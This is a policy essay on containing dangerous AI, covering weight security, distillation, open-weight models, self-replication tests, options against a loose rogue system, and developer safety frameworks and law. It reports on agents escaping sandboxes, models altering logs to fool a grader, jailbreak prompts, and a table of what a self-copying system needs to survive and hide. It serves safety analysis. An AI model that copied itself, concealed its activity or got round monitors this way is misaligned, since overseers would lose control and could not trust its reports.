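In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that AI companies don't publish their security levels. The speaker also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2.

SL5 is almost certainly out of reach for now. A 2024 RAND report judged that nobody could yet achieve it. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 is still a first revision.

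Any placement of the leading developers between those extremes is guesswork. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, reports that researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems, where they saw some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach its weights or source code, and that it noticed some of the activity and closed the access the same day. A company may guard its weights far better than its personnel files, so the incident is poor evidence of Anthropic's level. It does suggest that a skilled team can get into a leading developer's ordinary office systems without much difficulty.

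### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and by early March somebody had put them online for anyone to download. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

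Meta vetted the people who received LLaMA, much as Anthropic vetted its Glasswing partners. But Meta gave them the weights, so a single breach of trust permanently ended its control over the model. Anthropic's partners only sent requests to a model that ran elsewhere. A developer that wants to share a dangerous model with trusted outsiders has good reason to let them use it without giving them the weights.

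Guarding weights also doesn't stop a competitor from learning how to make its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte file, but it doesn't stop an engineer from taking know-how to a new job.

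### Distillation

Selling access to a model can pass on some of its capability even if the weights never leave the seller's servers. In distillation, developers ask one model, the teacher, a set of questions, discard the poor answers and train another model, the student, to produce the rest.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

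A developer that distills a teacher model into a student model pays for each of the teacher's answers once and can reuse it in any number of training runs. The student doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and training it still takes compute. But a seller can't prevent distillation just by guarding its weights, because distillation uses the answers it sells to customers.

Distillation is legal, and developers everywhere use it. Meta said openly that it used it to train its Muse Glimmer model, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

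Distillation can also get around vetting. Researchers linked to China's military have widely used it to train specialised models on the output of American ones, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. These researchers would be unlikely to pass Anthropic's checks for access to Mythos, but they can run a distilled model on their own computers without being vetted.

### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

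On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI.

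The accusations included claims that Moonshot had used output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless. It described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, adds that the agencies published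 no evidence.

Much of the other evidence comes from competitors of the accused. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The Reuters documents are more independent and leave little doubt that distillation from American models is widespread in China. They are weaker evidence of fraud, since many of them are papers that openly describe the distillation.

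### How much distillation matters

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies are also divided. Caixin reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse a standard technique with unlawful extraction.

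How much access controls can achieve depends on why Chinese developers trail American ones by so little. If the main reason is distillation, stopping it would give the leading developers' restrictions much longer to work. But if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own engineering, even perfect control over American models would delay them only a little.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 1/1,900 of the 30 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5. Even such a small share could still have been useful. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used the data in the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve hard problems. Those stages need far less text than the first one, and the quality of that text matters a great deal.

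GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to settle the question from results. Anthropic had not approved Z.ai to use Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai's model came close to it at building attacks within about four months. This may be weak evidence that Chinese developers can catch up without access to the best American model, because the agencies say Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. One company's restriction can do little about distillation when a competitor sells a model nearly as capable.

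Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more optimistic, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast. A model trained only on another model's outputs probably would stay behind it. That lag matters in a race between countries, but it doesn't make a dangerous capability any safer when it arrives a few months later.

Developers can try to detect distillation and close the accounts involved. The agencies also suggested secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never find out. This objection is strong, especially where customers rely on the model for medical or engineering work.

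### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer can close an account, repair a filter or withdraw a model from sale, but these measures don't affect copies on other people's computers. If Z.ai decided that GLM-5.2 was too dangerous, it could take down its download page and publish a safer version, but everyone with the old file could keep running and sharing it. As RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model is pointless once the model is public.

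Users can remove or weaken the safeguards on an open-weight model. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a user can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights because the model learns them in training, but further training can weaken them, as Anthropic's experiment on an open-weight model showed.

Sometimes an open-weight model has no safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. These results show only which tasks the models would attempt, but SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be just a few months behind the leading closed models in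 its ability to do such tasks.

Safeguards on closed models fail too. FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that could generally get xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to drop their refusals. xAI and Google can at least fix the weakness for every user at once.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open weights by pointing out that his company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Delangue's example shows a real benefit of open weights, and vetting can hinder defenders, since a small company under attack may not have time to apply for access to a restricted model.

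### What access controls achieve

Access controls can't stop every actor, but they can greatly reduce the number with the most capable systems. Suppose a developer's security keeps out everyone except ten states, and nobody has published a comparable model. If each state that got the weights had a 1% chance of a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be about 10%, compared with over 99% for 500 actors. Much of SL3's value comes from reducing the number of actors, even though it isn't designed to stop the most capable states.

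A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also keep records of how people use it. Anthropic could count the fraudulent accounts and the exchanges because they had passed through its servers, whereas Z.ai cannot count what people ask a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. But records help only if somebody reads them in time. The chat group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story.

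Anthropic's restriction on access to Mythos Preview was most valuable for the time it gave developers to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, used the model to add 271 security fixes to its April release, and that the total was more than 20 times its monthly average. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, it found 23,019 flaws, of which 6,202 were serious.

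Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them. Fixing 6,202 flaws in the four months before GLM-5.3 came out would have meant about 50 fixes a day, many of them by volunteers. Each fix also protects people only once they install it.

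## Whether a released system could be stopped or withstood

If some dangerous systems get past every access control, safety depends on what people can do afterwards. The argument from many actors assumes that people can't do enough, because a release is hard to undo and a single one can cause grave harm.

Undoing a release could mean deleting every copy of the system, or only stopping the copies from doing harm. Deleting every copy is nearly hopeless once the weights are public. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But weights do nothing until they are run on a computer and somebody or something sets them a task, so people may be able to prevent harm without finding every file.

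### What a system needs to survive on its own

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the safety group Palisade Research, distinguishes between a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent and an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. A person who releases an agent can buy its hardware, pay its bills and repair it, but the police can arrest that person. If the agent acts alone, there is nobody to arrest, but it has to obtain everything it needs by itself.

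| Need | Why the system needs it | Who could deny it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hardware | Its weights have to fit in some machine's memory | Cloud companies, and the owners of hijacked machines |
| Money | Rented machines cost money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Copies | A single copy stops when somebody unplugs its machine | Staff who notice large transfers, and owners who fix the flaws it uses |
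| Concealment | People remove the copies they find | Security companies, cloud companies and police who share what they see |

A large open-weight model might need eight data-centre chips, which would cost about $175,000 a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out that a system could avoid that cost by running on computers it has broken into. It might also use hardware to make money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

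People may also give an agent what it needs without thinking that they are releasing it. The OpenClaw user who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for an agent was already giving it money and a way to pass some identity checks.

### Tests of self-copying

AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying compute from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble copying themselves onto the compute and staying there.

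These tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and a system would have to complete several of those tasks in a row without anyone noticing. If it needed four steps and had a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that systems of the time could not reliably combine such abilities over long periods in the real world.

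Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. Only two of the studies dealt with replication, and their findings conflicted. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it is badly out of date.

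In May 2026, Palisade published tests in which models had to break into computers on a closed network and install working copies of a model there. Within 12 months, the success rate for the whole task had risen from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to an expert quoted by Live Science.

The researchers had put flaws in the target computers for the models to find. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who advises OpenClaw, described such test environments as "like soft jelly". He expected a company with even moderate monitoring to do better, because each new copy would require sending about 100 gigabytes across its network.

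Small models would be much harder to notice. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), both of Anthropic, tested whether such models could spread across cheap household devices. They split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens per second it would take about half an hour to write a page.

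In a separate experiment, they told an agent to spread across a simulated network of eight such devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at the setup step rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

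Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* identifies the main weakness of the study. GLM-5.2, the model that could do the job, has 744 billion weights and was too large to fit on the devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, but these smaller models couldn't do the job themselves.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, was harsher, saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target machines without a password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He is right that nobody has yet shown a small model spreading by itself. But two years ago the best models could not do most of these steps even on undefended machines, so the trend deserves more attention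 than the headline.

None of these tests shows that a system could survive on the open internet while people tried to remove it. That evidence may never exist, because a responsible researcher can't release a self-copying system to find out. Uuk and colleagues describe this as a limit on the evidence researchers can gather, and warn against treating the lack of evidence as proof that the capability is absent.

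### Cutting off a system that is already loose

The easiest system to stop is one that depends on a closed model, because the developer can close the account it uses. A legal duty to be able to shut a model down covers only the copies that the developer runs. If the system has its own weights and rents its hardware, the cloud company can switch off the machines and refuse to rent it more.

But the cloud company has to know which of its customers is the system. The system may look like an ordinary small business and spread its work over several companies, some of them in countries that won't cooperate. Banks have the same difficulty blocking its payments. METR thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary.

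Blocking payments does not remove a system from hijacked computers. Their owners have to remove it and fix the flaw that let it in. Zhou and Freeman expect that a system spreading across household devices would take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to a million in about 60 days. To make the number fall, owners would have to clean more than a fifth of the infected devices every day and keep them clean. A company could do that with servers it monitors, but few people know how to update a television box, and some makers never issue an update.

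Slow growth leaves time to respond, provided somebody notices early and works out what is happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack, since that would shape how other countries responded. The July incident had the same problem on a small scale. Hugging Face could throw the intruders out without knowing what they were, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and OpenAI took days to recognise them as its own.

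### Drastic measures

If ordinary measures failed, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure that the system runs on. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND. He chose them because one country could, in principle, use them quickly and without anyone's agreement:

- **An electromagnetic pulse:** a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, which damages electronics over a wide area.
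- **A global internet shutdown:** cutting the connections through which the system spreads and coordinates.
- **Tool AI:** specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system.

RAND found that none of the measures it examined for stopping a released AI system was reliable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that each had large uncertainties, could do catastrophic damage to bystanders and would be extremely hard to carry out. The measures could also provoke nuclear retaliation. Nobody controls the whole internet, so shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible, and even an attempt could devastate the economy.

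A pulse or a shutdown would also hurt the people fighting the system, who need electronics and communications as much as it does. A government would therefore be reluctant to use either until it was certain of the danger, and by then the system might have spread further.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told *The Guardian* that people will soon have no way to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself onto thousands of computers, Futurism reports. His timing is a guess that tests so far haven't confirmed. His argument is stronger for a system far more capable than its pursuers. Ordinary safeguards might not stop such a system. Patches fix only known flaws, and Mythos Preview has already found thousands that nobody knew about. Identity checks are designed to catch human fraudsters. A system that could predict its pursuers' next step might also keep quiet until it had enough copies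 to survive being found.

People have a good chance of stopping one of today's systems after its release, at least when it runs on rented servers and somebody notices it early. We have no comparable reason to be confident of stopping a system that is much better than people at hiding and finding security flaws.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even if people could eventually stop a released system, it might do enormous harm first. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a general account of how a single act could do such harm. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and they have so far relied on hoping that the urn contains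 no black ones.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The world would have to leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

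- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If ten million people could build such a bomb and one in a million wanted to, ten people would. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is one reason only nine states have them. Bostrom thinks it was luck that bombs turned out to be hard to make, since nobody knew beforehand how hard it would be.

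The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be for the world to be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

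In Bostrom's example, mass destruction requires somebody who wants it. If a released AI system could cause mass destruction on its own, it might only take somebody careless to release it, and careless people are far more common. However, nobody has shown that a released AI system could do damage comparable to what a nuclear bomb does to a city.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He expects little from halting technology or changing people's motives, which leaves much stronger policing and global governance. To be ready for any black ball that individuals could use, the police would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. But such a surveillance system could do great harm in the wrong hands, and a government would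 have to build it before anyone knew whether the urn held a black ball.

### Defenders with better AI

Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close if people develop an affordable protection against it. Optimists hope that AI will provide this protection. The largest companies and governments have the newest models and the most compute, so in most years the defenders' AI should be better than the attackers'. A hospital protected by this year's best model would then have little to fear from a criminal using a model from last year.

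Computer security offers some evidence for this. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun using their best models to secure important software. The timing is consistent with AI having contributed to the rise, though the count doesn't separate out the flaws that AI found.

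In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that better AI can defend against weaker AI to some extent and in some cases, but she doesn't want to rely on it. A better model protects nobody until people have built it into the systems that need protecting, and a small water company may not do this for years. The advantage also varies with the danger. A better model can find a flaw before an attacker does, but no model, however intelligent, can stop a nuclear explosion that has already started.

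### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Toner published her argument in 2025 in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to models. She agrees that AI could make massive attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but disagrees that governments can keep a given capability from them indefinitely.

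Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability keeps falling. A government can track the most advanced systems by watching the few largest data centres, but to stop anyone from having a model that helps novices make a dangerous virus, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

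Toner proposes treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparation could include better security at power and water companies, stockpiles of protective equipment, and plans for recovering from a major attack. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. So she supports limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, to give people more time to prepare. AISI also uses the term, and argues that strong safeguards on the most widely used models can help create a buffer even though they won't prevent all misuse.

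The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for resilience over nonproliferation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce and fragile, because a society that relies on keeping a capability secret will be unprepared when the secret gets out. They would put most defences where the harm would happen, in email filters, software and public health, so that they work whichever model an attacker uses. Resilience has since found support in national security circles. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) calls for putting it at the core of US AI strategy.

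The case for resilience is strongest when people can recover from the first few attacks and learn from them, and weaker when a single attack could kill millions, which is the situation that worries Bostrom. Toner acknowledges that a buffer might be too short, or the preparations too difficult, to prevent catastrophic attacks. When she wrote, she described open-weight models as trailing by months or years. The measured lag is now roughly three to seven months.

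### The test in computer security

Software should suit an adaptation buffer well, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Anthropic used its restriction on Mythos Preview as such a buffer, to give defenders a head start.

But publishing a fix also reveals that there was a flaw, and AI has made it much faster to turn that information into an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn fixes for recent versions of the Firefox browser into attacks before many users had received the fixes. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public, and the model built eight attacks that gave a user with few permissions complete control of the computer. Models sold to the public could also build some attacks once Anthropic had switched off their safeguards.

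Suppose that each week, half of the users who still lack a security fix install it. After four weeks, about 6% are still unprotected, or about six million people for a program with 100 million users. Attackers used to need much of that time to work out the flaw. If they need only a day, almost all users are still unprotected when attacks can begin.

Finding more flaws can therefore make things worse for people who update slowly. If an attack on each of June's 1,550 serious flaws cost about $1,000, as it did for Firefox, someone could try to attack all of them for around $1.6 million. Many would be harder to exploit or not worth attacking, but the sum is small for a state or a large criminal group.

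Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that reporting flaws to software makers and patching them weeks or months later is too slow to protect against attackers with AI. This is a good criticism of current practice, but not of adaptation itself. The buffer let defenders find thousands of flaws, and most of the delay now comes from testing and installing the fixes. Automatic updates would shorten that delay for phones and browsers. A hospital that can't restart its equipment whenever it likes will need other protection, such as keeping the equipment off the internet.

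### The test in biology

AI has also become useful to people without laboratory training. AISI found that every leading model it tested could beat human experts at answering questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than them. In AISI's studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Toner had already argued in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had begun.

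Vaccines are slow to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, and they still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. If open-weight models trail closed ones by as little in biology as they do elsewhere, a new capability could become public well before a vaccine developed in response was ready. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses would take longer still.

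Biological defence therefore has to rely more on measures in place before an attack. Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly switch products, and better monitoring for outbreaks. These take years to build, but they don't require guessing which pathogen an attacker will choose.

Defenders do have one advantage in biology. Besides advice, an attacker needs physical materials and equipment that can't be downloaded. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy a machine to make it at home. This rule would work even against someone with an unrestricted model.

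Safeguards can delay misuse somewhat, but only for closed models. When AISI tested two systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. A novice would presumably need much longer.

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines. Patched computers and careful banks would still hinder a system acting on its own. Further preparation requires knowing what the system will be able to do, and if it hid its abilities during testing, the buffer would run out before anyone knew it had begun.

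## Rules for developers who contain their own systems

Besides preparing for a release, governments can try to make one less likely. The few large companies that build the leading models are the easiest actors to regulate. They changed a lot after the incidents of 2026, mostly without being legally required to.

### OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

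OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone". OpenAI now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services like the one its agents misused. By November it was training its leading models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers.

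The other main change is in monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI reviewers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses a failure in June, when the staff on call let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

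On 20 September, soon after the new system was in place, a configuration mistake in the network isolation gave a research model limited internet access during training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

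The isolation failed again two months after the first incident, but OpenAI noticed in minutes instead of weeks. That is a large improvement, although a fast agent can do a lot in 18 minutes, and this is a single case reported by the company itself.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models and added a program that checks each command before it runs. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the sandbox, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

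Anthropic had begun much of its security work before the incidents. In April it started a company-wide effort that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders, and hardening its own clusters couldn't have closed a connection that a contractor had left open.

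Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision.
- Make sure that each task has a solution.
- Give the model limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
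- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Most of these conditions correspond to something that went wrong in 2026. They may also protect other companies, since several developers use the same contractors. But a tester that works mainly with open-weight models doesn't need Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI published suggestions for the industry in late September, including unalterable records of agents' activity. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the suggestions cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside a company.

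### What safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that describes what they will do as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Models that reach either one need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The framework has had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might be Critical for hacking and applied its strictest controls to them.

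However, the framework leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also puts two of the abilities that matter most for containment, self-replication and undermining safeguards, in "research categories", for which the company was still working out how to measure the danger.

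A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promises to encrypt unreleased weights and to run models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", but doesn't specify how strong the sandboxes must be or who may grant exceptions. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two days after its agents first got onto the internet without permission. The promise is so general that it is very hard to break, and it was arguably true even then, because OpenAI had restricted egress and the restriction had failed.

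SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Measures against loss of control were especially thin, and in their place companies often described research they hoped to do. Many also used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development.

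These grades cover what companies had written down by late 2025, and their practice can be better or worse. OpenAI's current ban on live internet access in training goes well beyond what its framework requires, so the company could drop the ban without violating the framework.

### Which incidents the law would catch

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already apply to large developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

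| | SB 53 | EU code | AI Kill Switch Act |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Securing weights | Developers publish their practices and must follow them | Developers set a security goal and meet it | No duty, except to preserve weights after an emergency order |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it | Covers development, mainly of models meant for the market | Covers only companies that offer the system to others |
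| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days |
| Were the 2026 incidents reportable? | Probably not, though OpenAI's is arguable | OpenAI's probably was, and others may have been | Probably not |

California's **SB 53**, passed in 2025, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 100 trillion trillion operations. Their frameworks must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, and they must regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI points out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

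SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident. Three of them require harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe, which means over 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would therefore not require a company to report the theft of its best model if nobody had yet been hurt.

The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to produce such deception don't count. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they almost certainly fall outside the law. OpenAI's incident is less clear. Its report describes models that tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated grader, but with little sign that they were trying to fool people. Lawyers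 could dispute whether a grader counts as monitoring and how much the risk of catastrophe had risen.

A threshold based on harm also excludes near misses. Booth writes that the Hugging Face breach had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Following the EU's code of practice is one way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The code is stricter than SB 53 about protecting model weights, because signatories have to secure them against outside thieves, insiders and the model itself. Signatories also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a cyberattack by their model or a theft of its weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

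The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description well. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. The company could object that an internal model did most of the damage and was never going on the market. But OpenAI says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not internal-only, copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Whether Anthropic's and Google's cases were reportable depends on how serious a breach has to be. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the public, so Google's public silence until September doesn't show whether it filed one.

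### The AI Kill Switch Act

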